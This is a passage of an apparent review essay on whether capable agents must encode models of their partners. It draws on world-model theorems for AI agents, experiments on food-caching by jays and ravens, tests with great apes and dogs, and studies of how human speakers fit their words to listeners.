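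The investigator repeats this for every *k* from 0 to 10. When *k* is 2, the right hand is the best choice, because the clerk has a 62% chance of granting more than two requests. When *k* is 3, the left hand is best, because he has a 65% chance of granting at most three. If the agent switches hands at 3, the investigator can infer that the clerk grants about three requests in ten. By asking similar questions about every action in every state, the investigator can build a complete predictive model of the environment.

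Richens and colleagues prove that if P is the true probability and P̂ the investigator's estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the clerk, with P = 0.3 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and at most about 0.02 at depth 1,001. An agent that can pursue long enough goals must encode an accurate model even if it often fails, although it may still be badly wrong about rare events.

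A version of this procedure was tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank as the agent's goals got deeper, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The proof needs only a small family of simple goals, and the agent only has to act, never to report a probability. It is not obvious in advance that competence at these goals would determine every probability in the environment. A sceptic might object that the goals are really predictions, and that an agent which always bets correctly on the clerk must obviously know the odds. This is partly right, since the theorem applies only to agents that are competent at goals of this kind, and a good sales assistant may never have faced one.

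The theorem also has an exception for agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even a rough estimate of the probabilities from such an agent's choices. An agent that can make one request, to either the clerk or his colleague, needs to know which of them is more likely to agree, but not how likely either is. Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent who never reacts to the other player is a series of one-step choices, so it is not surprising that the value learner did well without a model.

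### When the environment includes a partner

The simplest way to apply these results to partners is to treat a partner as part of the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) formalizes this by fixing the policies of some agents in a shared environment, which leaves an environment with fewer agents. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses a similar construction to prove that several learning agents can approach an equilibrium, where none could gain much by changing its policy. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment and has to start with a predictor that gives some weight to the truth about that environment, but it does not need to represent the other agents separately from the rest of it.

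However, few partners meet the assumptions made by Richens and colleagues. The clerk does, because he has no memory. A partner who plays tit-for-tat also does, as long as the state of the environment includes the agent's last move. A partner who never forgives a defection does not, because the agent can't get back to the state before the defection. Neither does a partner who may be a lifelong cooperator or a lifelong defector, because nothing the agent does can turn one into the other. Above all, the theorem requires the agent to see the whole state of the environment, and people's beliefs are hidden. The theorem has been extended to hidden states, but it does not yet seem to have been extended to several agents.

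Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that the result still holds when the agent sees only part of the state and may choose at random, provided that its failure rate is below one half. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the hidden states. An agent can achieve such a goal without ever finding out, but it has to know the probabilities to make the right choice at the start. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent may be optimal without knowing the hidden rules. The theorem might also be false if there were a penalty for taking too long, because moving at random is an optimal way to pursue the goals in the proof only when time doesn't matter.

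What the theorem implies about modelling partners therefore depends largely on whether the goals concern their beliefs or their behaviour. If the theorem's other assumptions hold, an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals about a clerk's beliefs, such as getting the clerk to believe that a form is complete, must encode how those beliefs change. An agent that only has to get the clerk to stamp the form may know what leads to a stamp and nothing about what the clerk believes. Trainers can reward success at getting stamps much more easily, because they can see stamps but not beliefs.

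Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses bets on future observations to study what an agent has to remember. Suppose the partner has a 90% chance of cooperating next after one history and a 10% chance after another, but the agent's latest observation is the same in both. If the agent's memory is also the same, it must bet the same way after both histories. Whichever way it bets, it will win half the time on average, when it could have won 90% of the time, so it loses 44% of its achievable success. An agent whose average loss is small can therefore confuse such histories only rarely.

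One of Nayebi's corollaries applies this to hidden "regimes", conditions that change the right answer to the same question. A partner's type can be such a regime. If an agent often faces bets it should take with a cooperator and refuse with a defector, its memory has to differ between the two. Unlike the theorem of Richens and colleagues, this corollary covers partners whose type never changes. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which the agent isn't told which environment it is in, so anything it knows about that environment has to be in its memory. An agent with an unfamiliar partner is in a similar position.

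These results require an agent to remember only what its bets depend on. Suppose one customer in the camera shop believes that more megapixels always mean better pictures, while another buys the camera with the most megapixels out of habit. An agent that only has to predict which camera each will choose can treat them alike. If it also has to predict how they will react when somebody explains what megapixels are, it must distinguish them. So the theorems can require an agent to represent something that depends on a partner's beliefs, but only if those beliefs affect what the agent is tested on. As Nayebi puts it, no theorem of this kind can force an agent to distinguish internal states that its goals never test.

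Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. If an agent is competent at a limited set of aims, its policy must encode a partial world model that covers the actions relevant to those aims. An agent that is good only at selling cameras would need to encode how customers respond to sales talk, but not how they respond to bad news. If this result carries over to people, engineers who want a system without a model of human beings would have to limit what it can achieve with them.

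### Would a complete transcript count?

An agent's memory could be a complete transcript of everything that has happened to it, and the agent could look up the best response to each transcript and goal in an enormous table. It would have implicit information about its partner but no separable model of the partner.

This agent satisfies most of the theorems. A table that assigns responses to situations is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model. An observer can attribute beliefs to each transcript, as Virgo and colleagues require. The procedure of Richens and colleagues uses only the agent's choices, so it would recover the same probabilities from the table as from an agent that planned ahead. They say their theorem shows that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one. Different histories always have different transcripts, so the transcripts pass Nayebi's test. None of these theorems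 can imply that a successful agent has a separable partner model, because this agent succeeds without one. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that the term "world model" is still so loosely defined that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one.

Another of Nayebi's corollaries, on "informational modularity", concerns tests that fall into separate groups. In the camera shop, some might be about the customer and others about the stock. Nayebi proves that a successful agent's memory must preserve the distinctions that matter for each group, but it doesn't have to store them in different places. The agent could use one code number, with 1 for "beginner, in stock", 2 for "expert, out of stock", 3 for "beginner, out of stock" and 4 for "expert, in stock". Because this number records both facts together, an experimenter who wanted to change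 "beginner" to "expert" and nothing else would have to know whether the camera was in stock.

Wentworth's theorem comes closest to implying separability. It requires the note to be as short as possible, which rules out the transcript, and the note guides play in many different games. But the note describes the whole system, and the partner may be only part of that system. The theorem also allows any code that preserves the right distinctions, so the code number would satisfy it too.

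Real agents have to compress such a table, and a separable partner model is one way to do that. Richens and colleagues point out that a network computes its policy from its internal activity, so if the network is capable enough, that activity must encode a world model. This is a good reason to look there for information about partners, but it doesn't establish what form the information takes. The obvious next step is a causal intervention, though Richens and colleagues warn that such tests can be circular. A researcher who expects an agent to act sensibly after an edit to its world model may already be assuming that it has one. This is less of a problem if the researcher treats the sensible response as a prediction, which fails if the edit has no effect or only disrupts the agent's behaviour.

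## Scrub-jays that hide food from onlookers, and a simulated bird that does the same

Researchers can't overwrite a jay's memory of an onlooker and test how its behaviour changes, so they have to infer what food-hiding birds know about each other from what the birds do. Western scrub-jays bury food to retrieve later, and steal food they have seen other jays bury. In captivity they will hide worms in ice-cube trays, which lets researchers control who is watching. *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* (Emery and Clayton, 2016) describes their 2001 experiment, in which jays filled one tray while another jay watched from the next cage, and a second tray in private. Three hours later, with no onlooker present, the jays dug up food from the first tray and hid it in new places, which biologists call re-caching. They did this much less with food they had hidden in private.

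*Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’* (van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk, 2012) summarises a later experiment by Joanna Dally, Emery and Clayton that varied the onlooker. Each jay had one tray near its neighbour's cage and one farther away. When a neighbour could see them, the jays preferred the far tray. Once they were alone again, they re-cached more if the onlooker had been dominant than if it had been subordinate. They also seemed to take more from the near tray, although there were too few birds to test this statistically.

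### Knowledge, rules and the logical problem

This behaviour is adaptive because a thief who saw the food go in will now search the wrong place. The jay might be attributing knowledge to the onlooker, reasoning that it saw where the worms went, so it knows where they are and will take them unless the jay moves them. Or the jay might be following rules learned from losing food, such as "hide food far from other birds" and "move anything you hid in company".

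An experiment that separates these explanations is hard to design. A jay can't directly observe that another bird sees something, so it has to rely on cues such as where the onlooker stood, which way its head pointed and whether anything was in the way. Any cue the jay could use to work out what the onlooker saw could also trigger a learned rule. Sceptics call this the logical problem. The jays in the 2001 experiment were alone when they re-cached, so they weren't reacting to another bird's gaze at the time, but Bugnyar and colleagues point out that the jays could have remembered that gaze from earlier.

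Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything remotely resembling*, argue that experiments have not shown theory of mind in other animals. *Chimpanzee minds* offers an evolutionary reason for this problem. The common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees may already have recognised patterns in behaviour, and humans may later have evolved a way to explain them by mental states. Both species would then do much the same things, but only humans would think about minds while doing them.

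Sceptics seem to need a new learned rule to explain each result, and some of these rules would be hard to learn. To learn to move food from the near tray, a jay would have to remember how far each hiding place was from each onlooker and relate that distance to how often thieves struck. In a small aviary, distance probably has little effect on theft.

### A bird that remembers only where it has buried and searched

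Van der Vaart and colleagues wrote a program, called a virtual bird, to show that the jays' behaviour requires neither knowledge of other minds nor a long list of rules. Its memory, adapted from a standard model of human memory, records where it has buried food, where it has searched and whether each search succeeded. A memory is stronger if the event was recent or happened often. The program starts with one rule, assumed to have been learned before the experiment, against hiding food close to other birds. The rest of its behaviour comes from a chain of causes.

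1. An onlooker causes stress.
2. Stress makes the bird hide more food. With no extra food available, it digs up worms that it has just buried and hides them elsewhere.
3. The bird now remembers burying worms in several places that are empty.
4. Hours later, alone, it searches those places and finds nothing.
5. The failed searches cause more stress, so it re-caches the worms that it does find.

Whenever the virtual bird finds a worm, it works out what share of its remembered searches in that tray have failed, giving more weight to stronger memories. It re-caches the worm if the share is above 0.6. Suppose a bird buries four worms in front of an onlooker and moves each of them twice. It now remembers 12 hiding places, and eight of them are empty. If all its memories were equally strong, its share of failed searches would end up at 8/12, or about 0.67. A bird that buried four worms in private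 and left them alone remembers four places, all full, so its share would be close to zero.

The program reproduced the effects of an onlooker's presence, rank and distance. Dominant onlookers caused more stress, so the simulated bird moved more worms at the start, became more confused and re-cached more later. Distance mattered because the bird had put only about a quarter of its worms in the near tray. Searches in that tray failed more often, so the bird was more likely to move whatever it found there.

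The modellers built some of this in. They assumed that dominant birds are more stressful, and they chose the strength of the bird's dislike of the near tray to match the real jays' choices. They also tuned three general settings, such as how fast memories fade, although the results depended only mildly on the exact values. They did not build in any link between the onlooker and the bird's behaviour hours later. By then the virtual bird has no record of who watched it, how near they were or whether anyone watched at all.

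The virtual bird still has implicit partner information. It would remember many more hiding places than it had worms, so someone who inspected its memory might guess that another bird had been present. But it has no state that an experimenter could change from "watched" to "unwatched", and its memories of failed searches would be much the same if a human had emptied part of the tray. In this it resembles the value learner in Rock, Paper, Scissors, whose three numbers could as easily have come from playing slot machines.

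### Forty peanuts and an empty tray

Van der Vaart and colleagues cautioned that their simulation did not show how real jays work, and they listed four predictions that could prove it wrong. Jays that re-cache a lot when alone should already have been moving food while the onlooker was there. They should start re-caching only after several failed searches. They should take more from emptier trays. And any source of stress should make them re-cache more, whether or not another bird is involved.

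Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested the last of these with eight jays. Each jay hid peanuts in a tray, and the experimenters secretly removed them all. About half an hour later, the jay got the tray back, together with a new tray and 40 more peanuts. In a comparison session, the jay got a tray in which it had never been able to hide anything, so finding that tray empty should not have surprised it. If the shock of theft makes jays hide food, they should have hidden more after the theft than in the comparison session, but they hid about the same amount (p = .73). They evidently noticed the theft, because they put a smaller share of the new peanuts in the robbed tray than in the comparison tray.

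In a variation on the original experiment, the same jays hid peanut halves in a single tray over two sessions, one in front of an onlooker and one in private. Small marks on the peanuts showed which session they came from. Later, alone, the jays were more likely to retrieve the peanuts that the onlooker had seen them hide (p = .031, one-tailed). The virtual bird could not do this. It decides whether to move food based on how its searches in the whole tray have gone, so it would treat peanuts from both sessions alike.

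This second result seems more damaging to the stress explanation than the first. But with eight birds, a p-value of .73 can't rule out a modest effect. The jays in the theft experiment were also hiding new peanuts, not moving old ones, so someone could reply that stress affects only re-caching. Thom and Clayton left the other three predictions untested. They counted how many peanuts the jays had hidden by the end of each session but not how often the jays moved them, so they acknowledge that watched birds may have been moving their food around, as the virtual bird does.

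Still, the virtual bird as written probably doesn't describe scrub-jays accurately. It matched the results of two experiments without any model of the onlooker, but it failed when Thom and Clayton rearranged the trays. A simple explanation that fits the data shows that a partner model isn't needed to explain them, but the animal may still have one.

The failure of this explanation doesn't show that jays attribute knowledge, either. If the virtual bird also remembered how uneasy it felt when it buried each item, and moved the items with the strongest such memories, it would pick out the right peanuts from a shared tray without attributing knowledge to anyone. Van der Vaart and colleagues suggest something similar to explain evidence that scrub-jays keep track of which onlooker saw which hiding place. They propose that seeing an onlooker again brings back the stress the jay felt when it hid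 food in front of that onlooker. But each such addition makes the stress explanation less simple, and simplicity was its main attraction.

### Ravens and a peephole

Bugnyar and colleagues tried to avoid the logical problem by removing the onlooker. Their ravens hid food in a room whose windows onto the room next door could be covered. When the covers were open and another raven could look in, the ravens finished hiding each item sooner and went back less often to improve the hiding place. Each raven then learned to use a small peephole in one of the covers by watching a person hide cheese next door and then going in to find it. It never saw another raven use the hole.

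In the test, the covers were shut, one peephole was open, and a hidden loudspeaker next door played raven calls and wingbeats. The nine ravens hurried more (p = .012) and made fewer improvements (p = .024) than when they could hear a real raven but the covers and peepholes were all closed. They behaved much as they had when another raven was looking in.

No other raven was present to provide a gaze cue, and the birds had never hidden food near an open peephole before. The new cue also affected two different behaviours, as expected if it acted through a single state such as "someone could be watching". So the experiment comes closer to meeting the intervening-variable criterion than the jay studies do. Bugnyar and colleagues think it also counts against the stress explanation, which predicts more hiding and more return visits under observation, because they found the opposite. This objection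 is weaker, because van der Vaart and colleagues proposed their explanation for scrub-jays and noted that other members of the crow family usually hide less food when watched.

Emery and Clayton admire the experiment but have several doubts. Hiding food quickly and leaving it alone are not typical ways of protecting it, and the ravens did not use more obvious ones, such as changing where they hid it. A raven that understood what a thief could see through the hole should have used the parts of the room the thief could not see. On average the ravens hid 2.78 items out of view and 1.78 in view, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .297). The holes were also low enough that a raven might have looked through, seen an empty room, and become wary of a bird it could not see.

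Bugnyar and colleagues had already argued in their paper against general wariness as an explanation. Wary ravens would have hidden less food or stayed away from it, but their ravens did neither and were reluctant only to touch food they had already hidden. However, the experiment included no trials with the recording playing and both peepholes shut, which would have shown more directly whether the open hole mattered.

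### Applying one's own experience of a barrier

The peephole experiment is a variation on a test that Heyes proposed in 1998. An ape tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that look the same from outside except for the colour of their rims. One pair is transparent to the wearer and the other is opaque. The ape then meets two people, each wearing one of the pairs, and can beg from either. It has never seen anyone wear the goggles before, so it can't have learned a rule about rim colour from their behaviour. If it begs from the person who can see, it must have used its own experience of the goggles, which psychologists call experience projection.

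In Emery and Clayton's 2001 experiment, scrub-jays moved their food to new hiding places after another bird had watched them, but only if they had previously stolen food themselves. Emery and Clayton think these jays may have used their own experience of stealing to infer that the onlooker might steal too. But van der Vaart and colleagues suggest that a jay learns that trays can move between cages when it steals from a tray that came from elsewhere. Until then, it has no reason to fear a neighbour in another cage. On this account, thieves find onlookers more stressful but needn't imagine what the onlookers intend.

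Experiments with barriers control the animals' experience more closely. In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) first showed chimpanzees a mask that was either transparent or opaque to whoever held it up. An experimenter then held the mask to her face and turned towards an object. The chimpanzees looked in the same direction on about 60% of trials, whichever mask they had experienced.

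Karg and colleagues got a different result when the chimpanzees could steal food. Two boxes had lids that looked opaque to the chimpanzee when closed, but the experimenter could see through one from her side and would pull the food away if she saw a hand. The chimpanzees had looked through this lid while it was open. They chose the box with the truly opaque lid in about 13 of 24 trials (56%). The effect was small but statistically significant. If they had been learning which box let them get the food, the effect should have grown over the trials, but it did not. They did no better when one lid was plainly transparent, so projecting their own experience onto the experimenter may not have been what limited them.

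Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, added a false belief. They introduced 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans to a cloth barrier that was either see-through at close range or opaque. All the apes then watched the same film. A man saw someone in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes, and then went behind the barrier. While he was there, the costumed character moved the object to the other box and then took it away. When the man came back and reached between the boxes, apes that had found the barrier opaque looked longer at the box where he had last seen the object. Apes that had seen through the barrier showed no preference. The difference was significant (p = .033), but only 30 of the apes looked at either box, and the box they looked at first did not depend on their experience.

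Dogs have not shown the same ability. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, tested 92 pet dogs with two tunnels, one blocked by a transparent screen and the other by an opaque one. The dogs could not see the screens from where they started, but when they wanted to watch the experimenter, 23 of 32 went first to the tunnel they could see through. They did not use this knowledge when judging what she could see. They followed her gaze equally often through either tunnel, and in a second experiment, dogs stealing forbidden food showed no preference for the piece she couldn't see, though they hesitated longer when she was in the room. Lonardo and colleagues note that the dogs had little reason to choose carefully, because nobody stopped them from eating both pieces.

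Even a convincing success would not fully solve the logical problem. An ape could learn from its own experience that a screen doesn't block the line between eyes and food, and combine this with a rule it already had about what competitors do when that line is clear. It would then be reasoning about the line rather than about seeing. Karg and colleagues and Kano and colleagues both acknowledge this possibility.

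Like Andrews's objection about detection, this objection counts more against theory of mind than against a partner model, because "he has a clear line to the food" is still information about the partner. The larger gap in the evidence is that each of these ape experiments recorded only one kind of response, so none shows that such a state guides several behaviours.

### Replications in Eurasian jays

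All of this assumes that the behaviour is real, but some of it has been hard to reproduce. Legg and Clayton (2014), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) conceal caches from onlookers*, reported that Eurasian jays, a related species, hid more of their food behind an opaque barrier when another jay was present. *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies* (2017) reported that Eurasian jays and scrub-jays preferred to hide the food that the onlooker had just eaten its fill of and so was less likely to steal.

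Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021), in *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, combined the two findings by testing whether jays took most care to conceal food that the onlooker both wanted and could see. Two experiments found no sign of this, so they tried to repeat the earlier results in three more. In the closest repetition of Legg and Clayton's study, the typical jay put 50% of its food out of view when another jay was present and 44% when it was alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The preference for food that the onlooker no longer wanted did not reappear either.

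Clayton co-wrote both original studies and this one, which used many of the same birds. They were about five years older by then, and Amodio and colleagues suggest that they may have lost the motivation to protect their food. Each analysis also included only about seven jays, too few to detect a small effect. But the original studies were about as small, and small published studies tend to exaggerate effects. Zeiträg and Jacobs (2021), in *The elusive perspective of a food thief*, add that some jays kept their food and hid it later in their home aviaries, which may have seemed safer.

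These failures concern where Eurasian jays hide food and which food they choose, not whether scrub-jays later move it. Thom and Clayton did reproduce the re-caching effect, but they tested only eight birds, and one of them was also an author of the original experiment. A larger study in another laboratory could check the result. Counting how often the jays moved their food while the onlooker was still there would also test the first link in the virtual bird's chain.

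## How speakers fit their words to listeners

Adults can think about what other people know and believe. But they may not do so every time they adapt to a listener, because conversation is fast and a less demanding process might produce the same adjustments.

Speakers use *audience design* when they fit a message to its listener by drawing on *common ground*, the information that the partners in a conversation mutually know. *Direct and indirect linguistic measures of common ground in dialogue studies* (Bovet, Knutsen and Fossard, 2023) explains both terms with an example like this one. A woman tells an old friend that she is going to their favourite restaurant with her best friend, but tells a new colleague that she is going to a vegetarian Indian restaurant in the old town with a man called Mark, whom she met in New York. Not every change that suits a listener is audience design. Someone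 telling a story for the second time may shorten it because she is bored with it, and the shorter version may happen to suit her listener.

Psychologists often study common ground with a matching task, like the one in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), *Referring as a collaborative process*. Two people each have the same set of cards showing tangrams, which are abstract figures with no agreed names. One person, the director, describes the cards so that the other, the matcher, can put them in the same order. They repeat this several times with the cards in new orders, and their descriptions get shorter. One pair in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), *Coordinating beliefs in conversation*, used 54 words to describe one figure in the first round, 11 in the third and four in the sixth.

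The shortening of descriptions alone doesn't show much, since people also get quicker at anything they repeat. Changing the partner is more revealing. *The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions* (Horton and Brennan, 2016) describes an experiment from the 1990s in which two people, A and B, came to call one figure "the bell bottomed jumper". In the next room, C and D called the same figure "the anchor". After four rounds the experimenters swapped the partners, and A had to describe the figure to D. A didn't try the short name she had used with B. She said that the figure looked like "maybe a person jumping in the air who is wearing bell bottoms", or that it could be a candle. She and D eventually settled on "anchor" and used it for several rounds. When A rejoined B, they immediately returned to describing the figure as a man in bell bottoms.

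### Five accounts of what A did

Perhaps A kept a model of what each partner knew. Her hesitation is good evidence for this, because she knew the name well and only D could have had trouble with it. But mutual knowledge seems to have no end, since A must know the name, know that B knows it, know that B knows that she knows it, and so on. Around 1980, Clark and Marshall proposed a shortcut in which speakers keep something like a diary of who was present on which occasions. If A remembers that she, B and the figure were all openly there when the name came up, she can treat the name as shared with B, but she has no such memory for D.

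Speakers seem to keep track of more than who was present. In *Compensating for an Inattentive Audience*, speakers learned the names of cartoon monsters alongside two other people and then described the monsters to them. Speakers gave fuller descriptions to a partner who had seemed inattentive while the group was learning the names, but not to one who had seemed inattentive during an unrelated task. This is what we would expect if speakers take into account whether a partner learned the names.

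Keysar and Horton (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, argue that speakers begin by planning from their own point of view. In their experiment, as the University of Edinburgh's *Common Ground* describes it, a speaker might have to describe a triangle while seeing a smaller one that the listener could not see. On their account, she first plans to say "the big triangle", then checks the plan and drops "big" if she notices that the listener can't see the smaller one. This is efficient because partners usually share their surroundings, so words that suit the speaker usually suit the listener too.

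People can be egocentric even with plenty of time to check. In *Stick or Switch*, Rogers and Fay (2016) showed 112 people their own written descriptions of abstract shapes next to a partner's, and asked which one they would send to help the partner pick out the shape. People sent their own description 67% of the time, though the partner's might seem the obvious choice. They mostly sent whichever description they rated as clearer, but they gave the ratings after choosing and may have been justifying their choices. A rule like "send the clearer one" needs no model of the partner. Yet in an earlier experiment that Rogers and Fay discuss, speakers describing where an object was took the partner's viewpoint on 81% to 90% of trials. Egocentrism seems to depend on the task, and people overcome it most easily when they need only one simple fact, such as which side of the table the partner is on.

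Pickering and Garrod explain convergence by priming. Hearing a word makes it come to mind more easily, so partners pick up each other's words and come to see the figures in the same way, without either of them considering what the other knows. They think speakers turn to full common ground mainly when a misunderstanding becomes obvious. Priming would explain how people coordinate so quickly, and it very likely contributes. But it can't easily explain what A did, since "the bell bottomed jumper" had worked most recently and should have come to mind first. Nor does it explain why she and B went straight back to bell bottoms after her several rounds of "anchor" with D.

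Horton and Gerrig think that ordinary memory can explain both. A's memories of the figure, the name and B are linked, so seeing B and the figure together brings back the name, much as a song can bring back a holiday. They call this *resonance*. With D, the name comes back less readily or feels less familiar, and A hedges. On this account, speakers would need no special mechanism for conversation, because memory already works this way. Horton and Gerrig accept that people sometimes reason deliberately about a listener, like the caller in one recorded telephone conversation who said, "I'm trying to think if you had ever met this guy", but they think this takes too much effort to happen all the time.

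Finally, Brennan and Alexia Galati suggest that a speaker keeps track of a simple either/or fact, such as whether the partner has heard something before, which they call a *one-bit* model. Establishing the fact may take some thought, but using it afterwards takes almost no effort. This would explain why adaptation is often fast when the relevant difference between listeners is simple, even though detailed reasoning about other minds is slow.

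These accounts overlap. Horton and Brennan, who started from the memory and one-bit accounts, now regard the two as complementary. The one-bit account describes what a speaker might record about a partner, and the memory account describes how that information comes to mind when she needs it.

### A test of the partner as a reminder

If a partner's presence calls up the words linked with that partner, people should name things faster when that partner is there. Horton tested this in 2007. Participants completed some words, such as "banjo", with one research assistant and other words with another. They then named pictures as fast as they could with one of the assistants sitting beside them. They were 86 milliseconds faster when they had completed the word with that assistant.

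In *The Influence of Partner-Specific Memory Associations on Picture Naming*, Brown-Schmidt and Horton (2014) tried three times to reproduce this finding. One attempt used the original materials and 49 participants, about three times as many as the original study.

| Experiment | Naming time with the linked partner | Naming time with the other partner |
|---|---|---|
| Horton's original | 863 ms | 949 ms |
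| First repetition | 846 ms | 849 ms |
| Second repetition, with the original materials | 1,004 ms | 977 ms |
| Third repetition | 1,023 ms | 1,016 ms |

The advantage disappeared even though participants remembered the links. In the first two repetitions, they could say which assistant went with a word about four times in five. This is strong evidence against the idea that a partner's mere presence makes the right words easier to say. It doesn't rule out the memory account, because the assistants did not need the names for anything, and a partner may be a stronger reminder when the speaker is trying to tell them something.

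### A cartoon told three times

Galati and Brennan (2010), in *Attenuating information in spoken communication*, wanted to separate what is easy for the speaker from what the listener needs. Twenty speakers watched a Road Runner cartoon and told the story three times, twice to one listener and once to another. The listener who heard it only once came last for half the speakers and second for the rest.

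The design allows two comparisons. The first is between a speaker's first telling and her later telling to a new listener. The story is new to the listener both times, but the speaker is more practised in the later telling, so it should be shorter if speakers shorten stories because repetition makes them easier or duller to tell. The second is between her two later tellings. She is practised in both, but only one of the listeners already knows the story, so that listener should hear a shorter version if speakers shorten stories for the listener.

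Speakers retold a story about as fully to a new listener as they had the first time, but shortened it for a listener who had already heard it. For that listener, they left out about two more of the 85 events on the researchers' list, used about 0.9 fewer words for each event, and gave less detail. Forty other students then heard the same words cut from different tellings, such as a speaker's three versions of one noun. On a five-point scale of clarity, they rated words spoken to a new listener 3.67 on average and words from a repeat for the old listener 3.38, although this difference was less consistent from word to word. The words did not differ reliably in length.

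These results are hard to explain by priming or practice alone. They don't refute Keysar and Horton, since a speaker could plan egocentrically and correct herself before speaking, and Galati and Brennan say that their task could not show when the adjustment happened. They also can't rule out a full partner model, which would include whether the listener had heard the story. However, speakers did not consistently use the same wording with the same listener. One told one listener that a rock "backfires" and the other that it "ricochets back into him", but such matches were only slightly more common than chance, and only when the two tellings to the same listener came one after the other. This weak consistency fits a single bit recording whether the listener had heard the story better than it fits a complete record, which would have included the wording, though the speakers also had little reason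 to care about the wording.

Horton and Brennan describe another experiment that shows when speakers take extra time to work out what a partner needs. Korean does not distinguish "b" from "p" at the end of a word. Koreans speaking English to a native speaker usually made no clear distinction either, but they did when the partner had to tell a card labelled "bib" from one nearby labelled "bip". The first time this happened, they took longer to start speaking. When they later needed a similar distinction between different words, they started as quickly as usual. They seem to have worked something out once and reused it, as the one-bit account predicts, though what they stored may have been a fact about the task ("endings matter here") and not about the partner. They also made the distinction when they had just heard the partner produce a similar sound, so priming helped them in the same task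 too.

### Adapting without remembering who knows what

Damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for remembering events, can leave people with severe amnesia but normal language and intelligence. If audience design relies on memories of past conversations, these patients should struggle with it.

In matching tasks, some patients can fit their descriptions to a partner even though they can't reliably say which figures they saw with that partner. Yoon, Duff and Brown-Schmidt, in *When is declarative memory necessary for audience design?*, had three patients and four healthy people sort animal figures five times with one partner and human figures five times with another. Speakers then described figures to both partners, alternating between them at random. Because both partners were equally familiar, speakers couldn't succeed by simply saying more to a stranger. The patients, like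 the healthy speakers, gave longer descriptions to whichever partner had not seen the figure before. But when asked which partner they had seen each figure with, the patients were right 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the healthy speakers were right 92% of the time.

In *Evidence of Audience Design in Amnesia*, Clough, Hilverman and colleagues (2022) gave patients with amnesia a task with no shared history to rely on. Four patients and 11 healthy people explained how to tie a shoelace, make coffee, heat up leftovers and change a lightbulb, first to an adult and then, half an hour later, to an imaginary eight-year-old pictured on a screen. The patients made about five more gestures per 100 words for the child (p = .04), mostly gestures that depicted something, such as unscrewing a bulb. They did not use significantly more words or steps. Clough and colleagues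 suggest that the patients could not recall enough about children to imagine what a child would need to hear, while gesture may draw on a kind of memory that their brain damage had spared.

The contrast between gesture and speech is weaker than it sounds. In the statistical model, the patients used about 20% more words for the child and the healthy group about 45% more, but with so few people the difference between the groups was not significant. The healthy speakers did not gesture more for the child. Everyone addressed the child second, so the patients may have gestured more because of the order. The finding is a reason to suspect that people adapt by several mechanisms at once, but a study of four patients can't establish that.

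Patients with amnesia do fail some tests that look easy. *How Do I Remember That I Know You Know That I Know?* (Rubin, Brown-Schmidt and colleagues, 2011) studied them as listeners. In the Association for Psychological Science's summary, a participant tells the experimenter that there is an elephant in a compartment that the experimenter can't see into. After 40 seconds of talk about something else, the experimenter says, "Look at the elephant." There are two elephants, and healthy people look at the one they mentioned, while people with amnesia look at both equally. The patients could use common ground when it was in view, but not when they had to remember it. Yoon and colleagues' patients had sorted each set of figures five times, which may have built up a habit or a sense of familiarity that a single mention did not.

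The patients do not seem to have kept a separable partner model. In healthy speakers, information about who has seen a figure affects both how they describe it and how they answer when asked who has seen it. In the patients, it affected only the descriptions. We would expect this if they had implicit partner information, perhaps a feeling that a certain face and a certain figure belong together. They may instead have had a proper record of what each partner knew and lost only the ability to report it. Either way, a healthy speaker who can say exactly what her partner knows may not be using that knowledge when she chooses her words.

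### What a single bit can do

A speaker's belief that "she has heard this story" is about the partner, unlike a learned link between a familiar face and shorter sentences. In the cartoon experiment, this one belief could have determined which events speakers mentioned, how much detail they gave, how many words they used and how clearly they spoke. If changing only that belief changed all four, it would be a separable partner model, though about the smallest possible one.

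Four separate habits, all triggered by the sight of the same listener, could produce the same results. In the cartoon experiment, as Galati and Brennan acknowledge, listeners who knew the story had always heard it from the speaker. A transfer test, in which the speaker learns that a stranger has heard the story from somebody else, would help to distinguish such habits from the use of knowledge about the listener. If she adjusted all four aspects of her speech at once, she would probably be using a fact about the listener. If she told the story in full, her earlier adjustments may have been responses only to her memory of having told it to the earlier listener.

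A speaker can also combine bits, each a yes-or-no fact about the partner. Galati and Brennan mention others, such as whether the partner can see what the speaker is doing, has a picture of what they are discussing, or speaks the same language. Five independent bits would distinguish 32 kinds of listener. Speakers' actual records of their partners are probably less clear-cut, and Horton and Brennan expect them to vary in strength as other memories do.

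But no number of such facts would let the speaker work out what her listener will conclude. Suppose the listener misheard the ending and thinks that the coyote caught the Road Runner. The speaker has recorded only that the listener heard the ending, so she skips it and cannot foresee what the listener will say next. Quillien and Taylor-Davies's two-valued observer, who sorted people into the knowledgeable and the ignorant, had the same weakness. To predict the listener's mistake, the speaker would have to represent the false belief itself.

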